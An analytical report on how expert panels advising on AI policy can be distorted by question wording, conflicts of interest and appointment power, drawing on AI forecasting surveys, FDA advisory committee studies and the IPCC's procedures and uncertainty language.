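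Few members probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Probably some members answered as asked and others gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the 23% mixes two kinds of answer.

Bouchard also objected that members had to pick the closest of three scenarios, so "slow" had to cover any future with less progress than it described. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario ambitious, because it included robots in some homes that were able to load a dishwasher, and thought the chance of such capabilities by 2030 was below one in 1,000. Some other people told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Whichever view is closer to the truth, the lowest option on a list influences what members consider a cautious answer.

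The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the main criticism and corrected its report. It now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that even an expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what colleagues will say.

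Both points have merit, but neither helps an official learn what the experts believe about AI. A member who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel would recognise it, or may expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens. The error affected one question out of 18, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was likely to be quoted on its own.

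LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoided part of the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute still headlined the result "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", as if the question had been about AI itself rather than the panel's agreement. The article also uses two standards for AGI that could be met years apart, the 90th percentile in the main text and "top human performance" in a footnote.

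### Percentages and odds

The largest known wording effect in this field comes from a survey of the public. The survey was part of the research on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced in 2023. When people answered with a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. When people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" in a follow-up survey, the median was 1 in 15 million.

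The second answer is 750,000 times smaller than the first. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government could justify almost any spending on AI safety with the first figure but almost none with the second.

The two versions of the question differed in more than format. Before answering in odds, people saw ten examples of other probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Several of these events were very unlikely, so the examples may have lowered the estimates as much as the format did. One reader of the announcement proposed testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. If the format is responsible, the second group should still give very low answers.

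It is also unclear how much the result applies to experts, because the survey tested only the public. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would change the experts' estimates enormously.

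AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would probably type 0 or 1. Many respondents gave answers above 10%, which are even harder to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. And people who had thought a great deal about the effects of advanced AI gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of people who had not. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that a percentage scale makes 5% feel like a cautious answer, because that would affect thoughtful people too.

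Smaller changes in wording affected the AI researchers' answers much less. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher one of three questions about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

| Version of the question | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 47% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 41% |
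| Caused by human inability to control future AI | 51% |

The time limit lowered the answers, as it should. But losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the figure for the third version should not have been higher than for the first. The four-point difference could be chance, or it could be that a vivid cause makes a disaster seem more likely. Experts answered all three versions in percentages, so we can't infer from the rough agreement between versions how they would answer in odds.

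A panel could ask for small probabilities both as percentages and in the form "1 in X", then show each member the conversions. A member who answered 5% in one format and 1 in a million in the other would see that these equal 1 in 20 and 0.0001%, and could decide which one they meant.

### Words for size

Words such as "substantial" can hide agreement between experts or make them seem to agree when they don't. Suppose two economists both expect a higher minimum wage to put 2% of low-paid workers out of work. Asked whether the policy would "substantially" reduce employment, one agrees because she considers 2% substantial, while the other considers it small and disagrees, so the tally shows a split even though their forecasts are identical.

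Müller and Bostrom describe an early 1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". We can't tell whether those researchers were more or less worried than today's, because "substantial" could have meant 5% or 50%.

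The Chicago economists' panel once used several words to describe the size of an effect, including "significantly" in its statement about fracking and exports. In 2022 the organisers kept only "substantial" and "measurable", which makes polls easier to compare. In a 2026 poll on defence spending, for example, the Clark Center asked whether higher spending would give growth a "measurable" boost and whether defence research would have "substantial" technological spillovers. The economists could therefore agree that spending would have a small effect on growth without saying the effect would be large.

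But economists can still disagree about which effects the Center's definition of "substantial" covers. Definitions also help only if readers know them, which has been a problem for the IPCC's probability words. For a question about AI and unemployment, the organisers could avoid these problems by asking each panel member for a number, such as the expected change in the unemployment rate over ten years. They could then count how many members expect a rise of more than one, three or five percentage points.

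A statement can use standard wording and still combine two claims. In a 2026 poll, economists responded to the statement that removing the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax would "substantially improve the program's long-term financial sustainability and make it more progressive". An economist who agreed with only one of these claims had no good answer. The organisers could have asked about finances and progressivity separately.

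### Names attached to statements

The same poll opened by describing a report from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, as "a reminder of concerns" about the programme's finances. Members therefore saw a source and a concern before they reached the statement. An experiment on economists suggests that such cues can affect their answers.

Javdani and Chang (2019), in *Who Said or What Said?*, showed statements by prominent economists to 2,425 economists in 19 countries. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, a source outside or further from the mainstream, or no source. Participants, who did not know that the names varied, agreed significantly less with the same statement when it came from the less mainstream source or had no name attached. Yet 82% said people should judge a statement only by its content.

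These economists can be defended on the grounds that a good author's endorsement is evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a statement has a 50% chance of being true and knows that its author endorses true statements three times as often as false ones. By Bayes' rule, learning the author's name should raise the reader's estimate to 75%. Without the name, the estimate should be 50%, and this difference is not a bias.

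Javdani and Chang tested what this defence predicts. If a source's name is useful evidence, readers who lose it should become less confident in their evaluations, but confidence did not change. Specialists should also rely less on names than non-specialists do. In the example above, a specialist who is already 95% sure that a statement is true would move only to 98%, while the less informed reader moves by 25 points. In the experiment, specialists and non-specialists reacted similarly. The effect also differed substantially by political orientation, which suggests that some economists responded to a source's politics.

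These results count against the simplest version of the defence but do not rule it out. Specialists may be as unsure as anyone else about an unsettled question, and economists with different politics may sincerely disagree about whose judgement is good. Either way, a convenor has a problem if every member defers to the same famous author, because the panel's answers then partly repeat that author's opinion, including any mistakes. A panel on AI should therefore avoid statements such as "Geoffrey Hinton argues that..." and present the claim to its members without the name.

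### Which remedies work

Randomly splitting participants between wordings is the best-tested way to find wording effects, and it can also show that a change is harmless. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI systems to the definition of "AI safety research" that half the participants saw. The answers did not change, so the researchers could combine the two groups.

Splitting a panel between two versions of a question works less well when the panel is small. With 40 members, each version gets only 20 answers. If about half of one group agrees with a statement, the share agreeing in the other group would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A small panel could test its wordings on a larger outside group first. It could also give each member both versions a few weeks apart, in random order, although some would remember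 their earlier answers.

Pilot tests can reveal misunderstandings that don't show up in the totalled answers. AI Impacts has test respondents explain aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. This did not remove the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations, partly because the organisers kept the old wordings to compare results over time. LEAP's researchers had to exclude a question about students' use of AI because so many members had misinterpreted it. A pilot might have revealed the problem before hundreds of people answered.

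Written resolution criteria reduce arguments about what counts. LEAP's definition of AGI, for example, specifies a level of performance, a share of tasks and a maximum cost. But LEAP also wanted a checkable answer, so it asked about a future vote when readers wanted to know about AI. To serve both purposes, titotal suggests first asking members for their own probability of each scenario, then asking them to estimate the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Readers would learn what members believe from the first answer, and the organisers could score the others.

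Publishing the exact wording of each question is the easiest remedy. Bouchard and titotal could find the LEAP error because the institute had printed the full question in its report, and the institute corrected its text within weeks. Adamczewski could compare the formats in the AI researchers' survey because the individual answers were available. A convenor should print the full question beside every headline figure, since few readers look for it in an appendix.

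### Who chooses the questions

Careful wording cannot make up for questions that a survey leaves out. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 researchers a list of 11 worrying scenarios, and for each one, more than 30% thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The spread of false information came first, at 86%. Participants could add a concern of their own, but only 115 did, so the organisers' list largely determined which dangers received a percentage. The word "concern" also leaves it unclear whether people thought a scenario was likely, or just terrible if it happened.

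Organisers also choose the order of questions. Müller and Bostrom first asked which kinds of research would contribute most to advanced AI, to "prime" people to think about what it would require before giving a date. They also invented a term because familiar ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", were associated with particular groups. These decisions were sensible, but another organiser could have chosen differently and obtained different dates.

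If the organisers of a standing panel ask ten questions about jobs and one about dangerous weapons, the published record will make the panel look preoccupied with jobs. Members can correct this only if they have some say in the agenda. LEAP tried giving them a say by asking them to list the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turning the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. A government panel could do the same with risks and policies, and could also publish the questions that members proposed but the organisers rejected.

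## Studies of conflicts of interest and of who appoints the panel

Panel members can give a slanted answer even to a well-worded question if they have a stake in it or if an official picked them for their views. The best data on stakes come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees of outside experts vote in public on matters such as whether to approve a drug, though the agency makes the final decision. Members declare their financial interests before voting, so researchers can compare their votes with those interests.

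### How members with ties vote

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Before each meeting, members listed their investments, consulting work, grants, patents and speaking fees on a form, and an official read out any relevant conflicts at the start. The researchers identified conflicts from the meeting transcripts because the FDA refused to release the forms. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had declared a conflict.

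Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and many of those votes were unanimous or involved nobody with a conflict. In the remaining 23 meetings, people with any declared tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as people without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Those with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely. For ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, the ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.39 to 1.39), but it came from only 11 meetings and is too imprecise to show whether people with such ties were more or less likely to vote for the drug.

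When Lurie and colleagues removed everyone with a conflict from the tallies, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the result never changed. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside their sample, 93% of the votes cast by people who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the other votes. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

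*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed a much larger set of votes, 15,739 by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough data to separate members tied only to the sponsor from those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors. The results are odds ratios. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, their odds of doing so would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise those odds to 2.24, which is equivalent to 69% voting for the drug.

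| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the sponsor, if 60% of members without ties do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The last figure probably rests on few people, since Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release on the study, does not list advisory boards among the most common ties. Consulting accounted for 34% of conflicts and ownership interests for 25%. Members who had taken fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Perhaps people whom several companies want to hire have less to lose by voting against one of them, or the interests roughly cancel out.

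### Guidelines and reviews

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the 21 studies found on several kinds of medical advice. It calculated how much more often documents recommended a drug or device when their authors or committee members had financial conflicts. The result is given as a risk ratio, where 1 means no difference.

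| Type of advice | Documents pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Each of the four intervals includes 1, so chance could explain any one of the results. The combined result is clearer, although the researchers decided to calculate it only after seeing the data. They also pooled 17,816 individual committee votes and found that members with conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). The ratio for opinion pieces is very uncertain, but a larger effect there would make sense, because an editorial writer has more freedom than a committee following a set procedure.

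The review includes only one study of a non-financial interest. Guidelines written with a radiologist on the team were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening as those written without one, but the study covered just 12 guidelines, so the confidence interval was wide (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists may favour screening because they earn money from it, because their profession believes in it, or because they know more about it.

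### What else could explain the link

None of these studies assigned ties at random, so the members with ties may already have differed from the others. A specialist who already believes in a drug is more likely to accept consulting work from its maker. Companies with promising drugs may also hire more specialists, in which case committees with more consultants would tend to review better drugs. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies had not adequately accounted for such differences. Lurie and colleagues compared members at the same meeting, which removes differences between drugs, but the members themselves may still have differed.

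Other flaws probably make the effect look smaller than it is. The FDA screens out some of the most serious conflicts before anyone votes, and members do not declare every conflict. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. A study that relies on declarations counts such people as independent, which tends to shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

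The strongest evidence of a causal effect is newer work by the same researcher who led the 2014 study, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter. *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026), a conference programme from the Health Economics Research Organization, summarises it. Kanter used 21 years of FDA data and the timing of drug reviews to compare each member's votes when they had a tie to the sponsor with their votes when they did not. This rules out lasting traits, such as a general sympathy for industry, as the explanation. Members with ties to the sponsor were 15 percentage points more likely to vote in its favour than members without ties, mostly on questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. Ties to competitors made no difference.

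That last result conflicts with Lurie and colleagues, who found an effect for competitors but none for sponsors. Kanter's study deserves more weight because it had a larger sample and a better method.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more sceptical. They found that conflicts of interest were weakly linked to voting for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but that the link reversed under a broader one. They also studied an act of Congress that in effect excluded members with conflicts. They report that the committees' average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what lawmakers would have expected. One possible reason is that the excluded specialists had been better at spotting weak applications.

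Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found signs of both bias and knowledge in panel members with industry ties. These members published more and won more government research grants. In a statistical model that estimated each member's skill separately from bias, ties were associated with both greater skill and more votes in favour of drugs. Removing the ties would have changed the chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

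### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

A convenor can respond to a conflict of interest with disclosure, recusal or exclusion. Under disclosure, the member declares the tie and takes part as usual. A recused member stays on the panel but sits out the questions that the tie affects. Exclusion keeps people with certain ties off the panel.

The FDA handles conflicts of interest mainly through recusal. Its staff review members' forms before each meeting and either recuse a member with a financial conflict or grant a waiver because the committee needs that person's expertise or the interest is too small to matter. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress, covers the 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025, with about 29 members invited to each. The agency recused members 15 times, or about 3% of the invitations, and granted one waiver. Seven other times it let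 members take part even though a relationship might have made them look partial. The public cannot judge whether those decisions were right, because the FDA still has not published the guidance on financial conflicts that a law required more than 13 years ago.

Other bodies differ mainly in who can see the declarations of interest. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these bodies.

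| Body | How it handles members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
| FDA | Keeps forms confidential, but publishes the size and nature of an interest when it grants a waiver |

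A public database lets outsiders match members' interests to their answers, as Van Gunten and colleagues did with the Chicago economists. Members may declare more if the review is confidential, since they don't have to show their finances to the press, but readers then have to trust the reviewers.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people discount advice too little even when they know the adviser is biased. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes two reasons for this. Advisers may expect the audience to discount what they say, and they may feel that having been honest about the conflict entitles them to push harder. Suppose the right figure is 100 and an adviser with an undisclosed interest says 120.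 After disclosing the interest, the adviser says 140 and the listener subtracts 10. The listener ends up at 130, which is further from the right figure than the original 120.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure they felt to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. An official who reads a panel's published tally probably feels less of this pressure than a patient sitting opposite a doctor.

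Later experiments found that disclosing conflicts of interest had mixed effects. Disclosure again led to more biased advice when advisers recommended house prices to people who knew less than they did, but it made advisers more careful in some other settings. It also helped clients who dealt with the same adviser repeatedly, because the clients learned to discount the advice and the advisers exaggerated less. A standing panel is more like these repeated dealings than a single consultation. Even so, Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

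A conflict-of-interest policy does not necessarily reduce the number of conflicts. The American Psychiatric Association adopted a new policy before revising its manual of mental disorders. According to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, nearly 70% of the new task force had financial ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition. Everyone responsible for the section on sleep disorders had such ties.

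### The power to appoint

A panel whose members have no financial ties can still be biased if one person chooses them for their opinions. This happened to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccine policy to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 of its independent experts. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes Kennedy as an anti-vaccine activist. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns.

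The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people and so had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires federal advisory panels to be balanced. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the new committee's votes. He also blocked a separate CDC decision to cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines.

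The government appealed only against the ban on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee without enough members to issue recommendations, because any new appointee might be blocked too. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed this remedy. Raymond reported that the committee had not met since the March ruling, had cancelled two meetings and would probably cancel a third later in October. The law therefore gave some protection against a packed panel, but by then the panel's votes had stayed in effect for months, and afterwards the country had no working committee to advise on flu shots and other vaccines.

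Rules about financial interests would not have prevented any of this, because the court objected to the appointees' qualifications and the committee's lack of balance. A larger committee would not have helped either. If one official picks every member for sharing the same view, their errors are almost perfectly correlated, so 17 votes provide little more information than one.

Fixed, staggered terms offer better protection. If 17 members serve four-year terms and about four seats open each year, a new minister cannot replace a majority until the third year. This works only if the minister cannot dismiss members early. Standing members of FDA committees, for example, serve terms of up to four years, but GAO notes that the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can remove them sooner. Dividing the appointments among several institutions would also make it harder for one official to control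 the panel.

### What is known about AI experts' ties

Nobody can yet produce figures for AI experts like those for the drug committees. This would require data on employment, shareholdings, research grants and access to computing power, which the leading panel, the UN's scientific panel on AI, does not publish. In a wider criticism of the panel's independence, Tucker and colleagues point out that its first report, in July 2026, came with no declarations of interests for its 40 individual members. An outsider therefore cannot calculate what proportion of them have worked for, invested in or received money from an AI company.

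Some senior experts have ties to AI companies. Paul Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board when he gave his estimates of takeover risk in November 2026, and Anton Korinek helped to organise the economists' statement of July 2026 while on leave at Anthropic. These examples can't show how common such ties are, because reporters are more likely to notice famous people at famous companies than a professor whose laboratory depends on free computing from one of those companies.

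Panels should ask members about shares as well as current jobs, because former employees may still hold stock. A researcher with $2 million of stock in an AI company would lose $100,000 if a proposed rule lowered its value by 5%. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company that the meeting was likely to affect. This researcher's holding would be twenty times that limit.

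Access to computing works more like a grant. An academic who needs a company's hardware, or early access to its models, gains nothing from a higher share price but could be left unable to do their research if the company ended the arrangement. A declaration form that covers only income would leave out this dependence too.

Philanthropic funding can create a similar dependence, though it does not necessarily favour the companies. A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation worried about catastrophic risk has a professional interest in others taking that risk seriously, as radiologists do in screening. The UN panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and the amounts they gave are not public. The Omidyar fund has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues. One funder can therefore support both a panel and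 a forum for its critics, though this is not evidence that either was biased.

Panel members can also have financial ties through an organisation, and these are easier to overlook. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to the conflicts of members from advocacy groups that take money from drug companies than to those of its scientists. An AI panel that reserves seats for civil society should ask who funds the groups as well as who pays the individuals.

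Nejstgaard and colleagues warn against calling every belief or school of thought a conflict of interest, because every researcher has them. A convenor can reasonably treat funding as a conflict and handle beliefs by choosing members who disagree with one another.

### Should insiders have a vote?

Employees of AI companies know things that a panel needs. They work with models before release, see the results of internal safety tests and know which problems their colleagues have failed to fix. An outsider may be judging technology that is already out of date. Excluding insiders could therefore deprive a panel of expertise, as Cooper and Golec saw at the FDA, where removing members with ties also removed expertise.

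AI researchers' private knowledge is also a reason for caution. At an FDA meeting, the company presents its evidence and independent panel members can question it in public. But an AI researcher who tells a panel that an unreleased model is safe may be unable to share the evidence, so the other members cannot tell whether the judgement is based on that evidence or on loyalty to the developer.

Members with a stake in AI companies might be 15 percentage points more likely to favour the companies, as Kanter found for ties to drug sponsors. On a 40-member panel, that would shift the tally by 4.5 points, or about two votes, if they made up 30% of the members, and by 12 points, or about five votes, if they made up 80%. Such shifts would matter only in a close vote, but the calculation leaves out any influence on the other members during discussion. The stakes at an AI company may also be much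 larger than a typical consulting fee.

Kanter proposes that the FDA limit members with ties to the sponsor and keep those with ties to its competitors, who have similar expertise. A panel on AI could do the same when the question concerns a single company's product. An engineer at Google could assess an OpenAI model, for example, though a rival may have reasons to be harsh. But a licensing law for all frontier models would affect Google too. Ties to several companies, which seemed harmless in the votes on drugs, would then add up instead of cancelling out.

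For rules that affect the whole industry, a panel could hear insiders as witnesses and leave the voting to others. Lurie and colleagues believed that the FDA could find enough independent experts, since 7 of its 16 drug committees had conflict rates of 20% or less. The pool of independent experts may be smaller in frontier AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models. Taking away insiders' votes also wouldn't end the companies' influence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel warned in its report that many safety assessments come from developers, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

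## What the history of the IPCC shows

The IPCC is the obvious model for an assessment panel on AI. It has reported to governments for more than three decades. In that time it has made a famous mistake and submitted to an outside review, and enough time has passed to check some of its projections. The review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), came from the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies. It remains one of the most detailed accounts of how a large panel goes wrong.

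### From outline to approval

Three working groups each write one main volume of an assessment, covering the physical science of climate, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), invited experts and officials first draft an outline, and governments then decide on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected leaders of each working group choose from these lists, though they may add people whose publications they know. They should aim for a range of views and regions, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.

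IPCC authors assess existing research and do none of their own for the report. Their drafts then go through three rounds of comments. The IPCC (2024) publishes the totals for its sixth assessment.

| Draft | Who comments | Comments on the three volumes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Experts | 61,513 |
| Second | Experts and governments | 124,235 |
| Final, mainly the summary | Governments | 13,889 |

Anyone can register as an expert reviewer of an IPCC report by declaring expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns that having served as a reviewer is not a qualification. Authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts. Once the report is out, the IPCC publishes those drafts with the comments and answers.

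Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it, in consultation with the authors. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". The full volume needs only "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion. Authors can reject changes to the summary that conflict with the underlying chapters.

When the InterAcademy Council asked participants about the IPCC's process, they complained most about the last step, government approval. Approval meetings run for days and often end with an all-night session, so large delegations and people with stamina can have the most influence. Some authors sit beside delegates from their own government, which may also be their employer. The council thought that governments' opposing agendas might cancel each other out. But governments that have agreed to every sentence find it harder to disown the findings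 later.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

A full cycle takes five to seven years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* dates the first five assessments to 1990, 1996, 2001, 2007 and 2013. For the sixth, authors could cite papers that journals had accepted as late as one to three months before the final draft. The reports are therefore fairly up to date when they appear, but officials may still rely on them six years later.

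Governments have been arguing since 2024 about when to publish the IPCC's seventh assessment. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will complete their second "global stocktake" of climate action at a summit in late 2028, and many of them want all three volumes by then. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that were left.

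| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the volumes in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. That argument is plausible, because authors started work only after their selection in August 2025. But a government that dislikes the reports' likely conclusions could make the same argument, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart.

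Bomzan notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the volume on physical science would be out by then. The other volumes would come too late to inform that phase.

The same deadlock nearly left the IPCC without a budget. Governments agreed on one for 2027 only on 4 December 2026, less than a month before the existing budget ran out, and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, as saying that work can continue, but "under very difficult conditions". A panel that needs every government's consent can lose years even when no one disputes its scientific findings.

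### Two scales for uncertainty

IPCC reports describe uncertainty in two ways. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood expresses a probability in words.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
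| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

In 2007, for example, the IPCC found that ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica had "very likely" contributed to sea level rise between 1993 and 2003. An author team using today's scales would first judge the evidence. If there were only one study, or if studies conflicted, the team would report low confidence and normally stop there. If several kinds of measurement agreed, confidence would be high and the team could consider a probability. The claim specifies two ice sheets, a direction and a period, so it is definite enough to be right or wrong. The team would write "very likely" if it put the probability above 90% but not above 99%.

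One author might put the probability at 91% and another at 98%, and both could accept that phrase. It leaves up to a 10% chance that the ice sheets added nothing. It also doesn't specify how much they added, which a coastal planner would need to know.

The InterAcademy Council doubted that the IPCC needed both a confidence scale and a likelihood scale. It observed that one could have very high confidence that a roll of two sixes is extremely unlikely, but that one could just call the roll extremely unlikely. The confidence scale adds nothing for dice, because everyone knows the odds, but it is more useful when evidence is thin. Suppose one coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another, oddly shaped coin has never been tossed. A sensible person might give both a 50% chance of heads, but ten heads in a row should hardly change the first estimate and might change the second a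 great deal. An official deciding whether to wait for more research needs to know how much new evidence could change an estimate.

### How readers interpret the phrases

The likelihood scale works only if readers attach roughly the same numbers to its words as the IPCC's authors do. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment in which Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group could consult the IPCC's table for converting the words to numbers, while the other saw the numbers in the sentences themselves, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

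In every country studied, people interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. More of their estimates fell inside the official range when the sentence included the numbers.

| Phrase | Table available | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

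Readers misread the strongest phrases most. If authors use "very likely" to mean 95% and a reader takes it to mean 75%, the reader thinks the finding has a 25% chance of being wrong, five times what the authors meant. Readers overestimate the chance of remote dangers in the same way.

The table did so little partly because hardly anyone looked at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, report that participants in the earlier study clicked on the link only about one time in eight. In a similar experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people what range each phrase covered in sentences from American intelligence reports. The overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones averaged 32% with no numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets. Links and pop-up boxes made little difference.

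Even when people in the IPCC experiment could see the official ranges, 60% of their estimates fell outside them. Some readers' views on climate change probably influenced their answers. The official ranges are also more extreme than what people ordinarily mean by the phrases. Budescu and colleagues based new ranges on how Americans use the phrases, then checked them against the answers of Australian and British readers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends changing the ranges and always printing them.

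The participants were members of the public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But training does not guarantee consistency. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn a fixed number for each phrase, were as inconsistent as anyone else when the context changed.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's best-known error appeared in its 2007 volume on impacts. The chapter on Asia gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. The chapter's next sentence contradicted this with a projection that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The claim that they would disappear came from a report by the campaign group WWF that had not gone through a journal's peer review.

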